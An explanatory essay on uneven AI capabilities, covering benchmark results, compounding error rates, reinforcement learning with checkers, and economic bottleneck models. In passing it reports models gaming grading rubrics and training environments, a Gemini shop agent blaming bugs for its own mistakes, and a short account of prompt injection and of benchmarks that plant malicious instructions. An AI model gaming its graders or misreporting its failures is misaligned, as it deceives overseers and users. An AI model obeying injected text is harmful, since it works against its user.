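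Most of the rise came from a better model, and the rest came from the software around it. The software matters most when the model reasons little. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in OpenAI's. Both improvements arrived within about six months of the launch. Companies could also have trained their models on the public games or similar ones, so targeted training may have contributed here too.

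ARC Prize scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. After launch, it changed the human baseline from the second-best player to a more typical one, so scores from before and after the change aren't perfectly comparable. But the change can't explain the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, because the spring models were failing to finish the games. The claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean that each person can. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a task in ARC-AGI-2, the preceding set of puzzles, counted as solvable if at least two of the nine or ten people who tried it solved at least part of it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the games' levels, and about half as many on average.

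It did so in games whose rules never vary, which ARC Prize says do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about language models, called the result a genuine advance but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He expects the model to do best where people can check its answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

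### What a 2% error rate does to a long task

An error rate of 2% sounds harmless for one question. Rojas points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time could still fail most tasks with many steps. The arithmetic is simple. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the task, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps at 98%:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error causes the task to fail, it completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. At that rate, a task longer than 34 steps is more likely to fail than succeed. At 96% per step, the model completes the 50-step task 13% of the time.

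This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that errors are independent and never caught. Each assumption is usually wrong, and the last matters most. If the model or a checking program catches a share c of the errors and the model then redoes those steps correctly, the chance of an uncaught error on each step falls to 2% × (1 − c).

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
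|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 61% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 100% |

Correcting errors takes little extra work when each step is easy to check. A model that is right 98% of the time needs 1.02 attempts per step on average, so 50 steps with a perfect checker take about 51 attempts. The Riemann proof, with 17 million lines of Lean, is an extreme case. A model with around 98% accuracy per line could not be expected to write them all correctly without checks, but Lean rejects faulty lines, and the model can try again until they are right.

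Agents also catch errors themselves. When GPT-6 Astra played one of the ARC-AGI-3 games with access to code, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Retrodict, another system on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, makes the model show that a proposed rule explains everything seen so far before the model uses a move on it. In software engineering, tests help catch errors. The best agent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long programming tasks, completes 99.4% of them, according to Scale Labs. These tasks take many steps, so the score would be far lower if agents had a 2% error rate per step and nothing caught the errors.

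A model also completes more long tasks on average if its errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose that on 10% of long tasks it gets each step wrong 20% of the time, and that it never errs on the other 90%. Its average error rate is still 2% per step, but it completes about 90% of the tasks instead of the 36% it would complete if its errors were spread evenly. It fails the remaining 10% almost every time, so the higher average doesn't help a company that needs one of those tasks.

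Error-catching works poorly when nothing shows that an error has happened, or when the action is hard to undo. Both are common in everyday office work, where an agent can email the wrong person in one step and the software won't flag it. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched in November 2026, gives agents 100 chores such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and booking venues. Each comes with a messy collection of emails, receipts and outdated records, and some contain planted malicious instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5% of the chores. In 15.7% of all attempts, across 12 models, the agent failed at least one safety check.

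So 36% is the minimum success rate for a 50-step task with independent, evenly distributed errors. Real tasks have higher success rates, and how much higher depends mostly on how quickly mistakes are noticed. The evidence is mixed on whether AI research offers such checks.

### Lapses or missing abilities

A lapse is a failure on a question that the model usually gets right, whereas a missing ability causes failure on nearly every attempt. The distinction matters for forecasts because checking, retrying and further training can reduce lapses, while fixing a missing ability may require a new method.

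Most of the remaining failures on the text questions in these tests look like lapses. The leading models on Humanity's First Exam could solve every family of questions at least some of the time. On SimpleBench, leading models now match people. A model that guesses too readily could decline to answer more often.

The evidence on vision is less clear. Models can also solve the exam's image questions with repeated attempts, but they score much lower on other visual tests. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Scale Labs' test of intuitive visual reasoning with pictures and videos, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6%. A model that fails almost half of the questions has more than a consistency problem, though the leaderboard gives no human score to show how easy they are. The 2026 AI Index, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that people read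 analog clocks correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the best model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is several releases old, so the figure describes the start of 2026 better than the end.

Learning from experience is the best candidate for an ability that models lack. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game that takes people two to four hours to play and dozens of playthroughs to master. Each model had the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played it 10 or 30 times. Epoch told the models that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes on their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21, and their scores did not rise from the first playthrough to the last.

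GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because of this same weakness. People get better at a new game without trying, and a model that takes notes but doesn't improve is failing at something other than attention. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require learning the rules by playing, but its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% a few months later. That jump doesn't show that the gap has closed, because learning within one game is easier than improving over 30. The most direct test would be to run Earthborne Rangers again with the models of December 2026.

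## Why capabilities are uneven, and which causes may last

A model that miscounts coffee mugs and a model that plays a card game 30 times without improving probably fail for different reasons. Toner lists four sources of unevenness: some tasks are hard to check, some information is hard to put into a prompt, some settings include people who want the model to fail, and some work is physical. Mollick, in One Useful Thing, adds that models don't learn permanently from experience. A sixth cause is that software converts text and pictures into numbers before a model receives them, which can lose details. An AI company might remove some of these causes with its next model, but others depend on customers, opponents or the speed of the physical world.

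### Practice with an automatic checker

Companies train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

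The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version of this procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final result with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The software then scored each answer relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

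If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps, although nobody had shown it how to reason.

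If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question. In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such training tasks for Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates. Several wanted a model to succeed on 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, before they would train on a task. This kind of practice therefore strengthens abilities a model already has in weak form, but does little for tasks it always fails.

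In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives three conditions for a model to practice a task. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. His example of a task that is hard to check is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

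Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if its answers are hard to check. So the benchmark record would look much the same even if models were also improving quickly at tasks that are hard to check, because few people would have measured that progress.

### Where progress sped up

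The same difficulty limits the best evidence that reinforcement learning changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight trend curves on four measures, judging each by how well it predicts later results that it was not fitted to. Progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit across these three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

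Epoch AI warns that the three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. It also cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because companies began at about the same time to give models more computing power to answer each question.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. It asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. A computer can score this code, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the result. Epoch AI suggests companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Karpathy has since widened his account to include companies' training choices. In a 2026 talk, according to notes by the blogger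 dsebastien, he described capability as roughly the product of four factors: how checkable a task is, how much companies focus on it in training, how well their data covers it, and its economic value.

### When no checker exists

For tasks such as medical advice, companies can have a second language model grade each answer against a checklist, called a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained a small open model on medical questions, scoring each answer by adding up its points on the checklist. The model's score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

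The checklist gave as many points for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about urgency, and the reminder was much easier to produce. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping related items, and giving points for a group only if the model satisfied every item in it, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

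Another language model applied the physicians' criteria, and a company with larger models and better graders might get better results. But *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models learn to game checklists in practice, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examines cases where a machine-written checklist gives an unsupported guess more points than an honest statement that the evidence is insufficient. Models still learn something from checklists, and *ImpossibleRubrics* cites earlier checklist training that raised scores on a medical benchmark by up to 31% relative to a simpler grading method.

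A company can also make a task easy to check by preparing it in advance. Wei's example is an answer key, which makes any mathematics answer trivial to grade. Startups now sell imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal in which a model works through a task and a program checks the result. Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. The interviewees worried more about quality than price, because models find ways to score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

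The economist Tom Cunningham predicts in *LLM verification* (2025) that machine checking will spread to all knowledge work as language models become better judges. The venture investor Brian Zhan, in his 2026 talk *The RL Environment Land Grab*, expects people to keep building graders that models can game. He puts more trust in real-world measurements, such as laboratory experiments. If Cunningham is right, this source of unevenness will shrink task by task. Work whose results take years to appear, such as business strategy, would be among the last to benefit.

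### How far practice carries over

Gaps could close without new checkers if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small open model with four billion weights. They trained copies on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy's training used competition mathematics with an automatic checker. Another's used open-ended chat, scored by a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

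| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a good deal, but then the gains stopped. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 65.0% on the conversation test. Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, so training with a checker isn't the only way to improve a checkable skill. Both results come from a small model answering single requests, so they are weak evidence about long tasks on a computer.

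A model may learn a hard skill without fully learning the simpler skill it depends on. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained tiny networks to make a prediction that depended on simple sums. The networks predicted almost perfectly on average but had learned the sums only in a patchy way, and on specially constructed inputs their probabilities could be off by about 25 percentage points. This resembles a model that proves theorems but gets easy questions wrong, though Tsiokos leaves open whether the explanation holds for large systems.

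### Information that never reaches the model

A programmer can copy a whole codebase into a model's prompt, but little of the university finance work Toner describes would fit there. She suspects a model built to handle Georgetown's procedures would have to be rebuilt for another university.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that the problem is deeper, because most writing about work only describes it. Computer code is an exception because it is the work itself, so a model that predicts code well is already doing much of a programmer's job. Training on strategy advice for the board game Dominion, by contrast, teaches a model to write convincing advice, which is a different skill from winning. For closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, Reed argues, no record of the individual steps exists in a form that companies could train on.

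Agents that use the same email, files and software as employees would remove part of this obstacle, but the owners of the information have to agree to give them access. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between AI companies and firms such as Shopify, Stripe and Benchling, but also note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. Access alone isn't enough, since the agents on ShellBench had the records they needed and still failed many of the chores.

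### Learning that does not last

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Information it picks up during a task stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, and disappears afterward unless software saves notes. Developers can train the model further on each new experience, but a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

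Mollick calls the lack of permanent learning a major source of jaggedness and thinks it may be harder to fix than researchers expect. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that companies pay suppliers to build training tasks for web browsing and spreadsheets, and argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. The spending is some evidence that a solution is not close, but a company that expected one in two years could still reasonably buy those tasks because it needs useful products now.

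Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method he helped develop, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another method to help language models retain new knowledge. Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best such method without a varied set of real problems to test the candidates on.

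Forecasters have no useful trend to extend here, because the memory scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and the Earthborne Rangers results showed no improvement. One successful method could quickly improve performance on many tasks at once, so it is harder to estimate when this gap will close than when the others will.

### Opponents and physical work

An agent that reads web pages or email can mistake text written by a stranger for an instruction from its user. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Training protects against these attacks less well than against ordinary errors because attackers search for inputs that training missed, so a model could handle 99.9% of ordinary messages correctly and still fail on every message an attacker chose.

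Toner acknowledges that models are becoming harder to trick. She still expects large differences between settings, because a military user faces opponents with strong reasons to cause failures and a scientist working alone with a model does not. Companies can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do without approval, but this also makes the agent less useful. General progress in AI may not remove these differences, because attackers can use better models too. People also fall for fraudulent emails, so a model might resist deception as well as a person does and still not be secure.

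Physical work fails Karpathy's conditions in a different way, because a dropped glass does not reset itself and a robot cannot practice faster than its arms move. If each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts had been a one-minute physical task, one robot would have needed about ten years, working continuously. Companies can use many robots, or simulations that run much faster than real time. But simulated practice doesn't cover everything. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has practiced for millions of steps and then meets different lighting or a lighter object. Researchers at New York University responded with a world model (a network that predicts the effects of actions) that corrects itself while the robot is planning. A solution to lasting learning would therefore also help with physical work.

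### Details lost in encoding

Models receive text in tokens, which is why they once miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Similarly, an image encoder typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. If those numbers don't show whether two thin lines touch, the model cannot work out the answer by reasoning. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Models have the same weakness with video, and NYU CDS reports that vision-language models can struggle to describe a patient's hand movements during stroke rehabilitation.

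Counting line crossings is easy to check because a program can draw the lines and record the right answer. The task meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, yet models have been slow to improve at it. Either the encoding is the main obstacle or companies have not thought such exercises worth much training. Companies can change both. They could encode pictures in finer detail, let models enlarge parts of them, or generate millions of practice drawings, so this seems the least likely of the six causes to last.

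### Whether models outgrow their gaps

Tomas Pueyo expects AI to eventually surpass people even at tasks it now does poorly, such as running a vending machine. Mollick replies that AI's abilities may be so uneven that they never cover all human tasks.

Pueyo and Mollick disagree about whether AI's weak abilities are improving slowly, as Pueyo thinks, or not at all. SimpleBench supports Pueyo, since models caught up with people on its trick questions within two years. The scores of zero for long-term memory support Mollick. An ability that isn't improving needs a new method to reach the human level, while one that is improving slowly will eventually get there.

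Toner expects AI to progress rapidly while staying weak in some areas. Users can scale up some capabilities 100,000-fold with little effort, while others are still hard to use even once. This view is compatible with Pueyo's endpoint.

Reed argues that the weakness lasts because models become good at what they get to practice. He reports that Mechanize, a supplier of training tasks, described one engineer spending a week on a single observed failure. He argues that if skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over widely to other tasks, companies would have demonstrated it by now. He also argues that simulation cannot supply practice for tasks that depend on a market, because nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose. He proposes "Toner's Law", that jaggedness will last longer than people expect, even after they allow for this law. He does not expect automated AI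 research to close the gaps quickly either.

The evidence for carryover is better than Reed suggests. Yin and colleagues found substantial carryover in a small model. Four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra did well on non-public ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, unlike the negotiations and markets Reed has in mind.

### Testing the 2025 predictions on transfer

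*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025, is an exchange between Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They discussed whether skills would transfer from areas where data is easy to collect, such as games and code, to areas where it is hard. Narayanan thought that models would have to learn much of their work inside real organizations, which would limit the speed of progress. Cotra thought that transfer might avoid most of this learning on the job. For example, a model that had practiced on video games ten million times might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million.

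Narayanan agreed that strong generalization from games, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. He added a second factor, the harm errors can do. A mistake in a research tool's report can be harmless, but a shopping agent's mistake can waste the user's money.

Cotra then asked whether it would change his mind if, in 2025 or 2026, a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said it would be a big shift. As of December 2026, the evidence is that assistants can do these tasks, but not reliably. The best agent on ShellBench failed more than a third of the chores, though those were deliberately difficult and agents may do better on ordinary errands.

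Simulations have become an industry, as Cotra expected, and models now train on simulated office work. This weakens Narayanan's claim that the learning must happen in real organizations. However, suppliers build the simulations for particular programs and chores, while Cotra described much broader transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and a researcher complained that many of the imitation websites are too buggy to be useful. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is the best evidence for Cotra's side, although outsiders don't know how much the model had trained on similar games.

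Narayanan also asked why anyone expected the unevenness to smooth out when reasoning models seemed to be increasing it. Cotra replied that the smoothing might happen all at once. She thought unreliable agents lacked one or two general abilities, mainly noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and would become reliable once those abilities reached human level. Toner describes an extreme case of an agent missing its own mistake. In 2025, Google's Gemini was running an online store and blamed technical bugs when it had failed to click in the right place. Both abilities still looked weak in the 2026 results of AwarenessBench and Earthborne Rangers.

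These results fit Cotra's diagnosis and Narayanan's speed limit equally well. The two accounts differ on what to expect from a model that notices its own mistakes as well as a person does. If Cotra is right, that model should become reliable at many kinds of errands with little training on each, but if Narayanan is right, it will still need practice in the organizations where it does them.

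## The argument that weak spots delay transformative AI

Suppose AI agents keep failing at many errands while models go on improving at mathematics and code. Whether the failures postpone transformative AI then depends on how the parts of valuable work fit together. The argument that they do postpone it has three premises:

1. Valuable work takes many different kinds of steps.
2. The steps are complements, so extra output at one does little to make up for a shortage at another.
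3. AI will stay weak at some of them.

If all three are true, the weakest step limits overall progress, so AI could be far better than people at most tasks without changing the world much.

The history of computing offers some support for this argument. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US income per person still grew at about 2% a year, its average rate since 1870. Jones allows that growth might have slowed without computers, so they may have contributed to it. Even so, one input can improve enormously while overall growth stays at about its usual rate.

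### How a small remainder limits the gain

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same formula applies to any job with a fixed list of steps:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [ (1 − f) + f/s ]

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour project and works 100 times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9. The other 10 hours don't change, so the project takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of about 9 times. People's work grows from 10% of the project's time to 92%.

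| Share AI takes over (f) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

If people still do 10% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than 10 times faster. But this cap rises quickly as the human share shrinks. Raising the AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by more than five, a larger factor than going from 50% to 90%. So the same formula implies disappointing gains from a nearly complete system and very large ones soon after somebody removes the last obstacles.

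### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that nobody can swap one step for another. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, businesses use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Car bodies and engines have a σ near zero, since a cheap engine is no use without a body. Two brands of gasoline have a very high σ. If σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of one input raises output only up to a limit while the others stay fixed, but at 1 or above there is no limit.

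Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that limit for a whole economy. Suppose AI makes output unlimited in tasks that account for a share k of all costs, and everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − k))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same cap as Amdahl's law. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive labor, which they estimate is a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP by about 19% (their paper rounds this to 18%). The result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples.

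Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low σ partly on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. Those estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper bounds. They also cite business spending on computing. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, that share should have grown. This is good evidence about computers that could do only a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about AI, which may keep adding tasks to the set and so raise k whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth in US private business since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year.

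The 19% figure also assumes that the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be about 78%. That is optimistic, since retraining a programmer as an electrician, for example, takes time. The true effect probably lies between the two numbers and would grow as people retrained.

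### How much of research AI has to do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025; not Charles Jones) includes this movement of resources in a model of research. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines in whatever way produces the fastest progress. How much AI helps depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

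The model measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which is another way of writing σ. A θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit while the other stays fixed, output at θ = −1 never rises above 2. An earlier study co-written by the model's author estimated θ in hundreds of scientific fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams whose members differed, and nobody yet knows whether the estimate holds when the input that varies is a machine.

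About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor, and much of that pays for buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI made every task that machines already do infinitely productive, and people kept doing all of theirs, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI did this for only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, the greatest possible acceleration is

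1 ÷ (⅔ × h)²

where h is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Greatest possible acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative for a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. To reach that level, AI has to take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. The more tasks it takes over beyond that point, the less productive it needs to be. If it takes over 60%, machines must become about 100 times as productive, but if it takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough.

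This result supports the claim that narrow superhuman ability isn't enough for a transformation, but it weakens the stronger claim that any weak spot prevents one, because AI could speed up a field tenfold while leaving 40% of the human tasks undone. How soon that might happen differs between fields. Nearly every task in pure mathematics or software design is cognitive, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, and AI research depends on computing power. Slower fields also limit how much rapid progress in a few others can raise living standards. Benjamin Jones calls this combination of bottlenecks, within fields and across the economy, the double bottleneck.

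His tenfold standard is demanding. He calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would multiply living standards by about 50 over the next 150 years. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by the eventual size of the change, regardless of its speed, could also call that transformative.

### Two cases from medicine

Mollick's clearest example concerns Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies of a medical treatment. In 2025, researchers led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, used language models, including GPT-4.1, to reproduce and update 12 of these reviews. According to the project's own page, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, this took two days and replaced about 12 work-years of ordinary effort. In a direct comparison with human researchers, the system found 96.7% of the relevant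 studies, compared with 81.7% for the humans, and extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7%.

But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that these gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, a figure that does not appear in the study's abstract. Even so, an expert had to deal with them, so the work couldn't be fully automated.

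Weak spots can rule out full automation without ruling out a large speed-up. If the cases left to people took 1% of the original effort, about six weeks of the 12 work-years would remain. This is only an illustration, because a share of errors isn't a share of time, and people did more work than this. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* no longer mentions the two days or the 12 work-years, and adds that people double-checked every discrepancy between the system's results and the original reviews. The checking was warranted, since the system had found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64.

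Filling either of the gaps Mollick mentions takes little intelligence. Agents in 2026 can open files and send emails, but a study's author may still take weeks to answer. Institutions can be slow in other ways. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists the system as unreleased as of 2026, so researchers outside the project could not use it, however accurate it was.

The clinical trials in Mollick's drug-discovery example are a harder case. If a drug needed four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval, and AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Mollick concludes that the bottleneck moves "from intelligence to institutions".

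Some of that waiting is avoidable. In 2020 drug companies overlapped the stages of their COVID-19 vaccine trials, and regulators authorized the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Better drugs would also shorten some trials, since a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Neither change would do much to shorten a trial that tests whether a drug prevents a disease that takes ten years to develop.

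Older technologies also spread slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. In 2005, driverless cars finished a desert race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

### Errors that users cannot predict

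A model's weak spots can also lead people to use its strengths less. Consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case didn't notice that it was bad at the task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explores how such surprises affect a person's decision about whether to use AI at all.

In his model, tasks are points along a line. The AI knows the correct answer at some randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its estimates are worst in the middle of long gaps. A user knows how good the AI is on average but can't see where the gaps are.

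Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. An engineer would calculate an average span of 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If they can safely tolerate an average of 6, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but not by the one they experience. Benchmarks that weight every span equally overstate reliability in the same way.

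Adding more supports halves the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, so the bridge is as uneven as before in relative terms. But the average span they experience falls to 3.4 meters, and they can cross. A cautious user can therefore come to accept better models even if their capabilities stay just as uneven, though users with more to lose will wait longer.

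Gans expresses this as a threshold. Let λ be the density of points the AI knows and q the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if

R = 3λq ≥ 1

Users who can't see the AI's gaps don't use it when R is below 1, so improvements in the model produce no observable benefit. Above 1, they gain 1 − 1/R of the value of a perfect answer per task. A user who could see the gaps would do better by using the AI only where it is reliable. Gans's formula implies that such a user already gets about a third of the value of perfect answers at R = 1, where the user who can't see the gaps gains nothing.

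The model is purely theoretical, and real users can learn which tasks to hand over to AI. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways. A faster remedy is for AI systems to indicate uncertainty, as some companies' systems already do on factual questions by declining to answer.

When users can't predict an AI's errors, they have to check all of its work, and by Amdahl's law the time people spend checking limits the overall speedup. If AI does a whole job instantly but a person spends a tenth of the original time checking it, the job gets only ten times faster. Checking therefore delays change most in areas without automatic checkers, which are often also the areas where models are weakest.

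### Covering the gaps and working around them

The most immediate reply to the argument is that people can do whatever AI can't. They already do, so a weak spot rarely stops work altogether, though the work can then go only as fast as people do their part. Charles Jones recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. When AI does part of a job cheaply, the part it can't do becomes more valuable. Jones thinks wages can rise even if AI takes over 75% of a job's tasks.

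People can also redesign the work so that it no longer needs the weak step. Mollick describes how AI models made presentation slides by writing code, which worked but produced dull results. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, was good enough to draw each slide as a single picture, and Google's NotebookLM began making slides that way. This did not require models to get better at writing code for slides. Work is harder to redesign when it has no such alternative or when the law requires a human decision.

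In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) identifies a related weakness in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has businesses assign each task to either a machine or a person, so better machines don't make people better at the tasks they keep. In practice, people often use AI to do such tasks faster. If an electrician with an AI assistant rewires a house in half the time, the task holds back output less even though AI hasn't taken it over. The effect would have to be large and widespread to matter, because the remaining human tasks account for most of the cost.

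### Reverse salients

The premise that AI will stay weak at some steps is the most open to challenge of the three. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem and resumed once engineers solved it. AI companies similarly concentrate on whatever is holding their products back. Mollick thinks this is why AI improved quickly at mathematics once its weakness there had become an obvious barrier.

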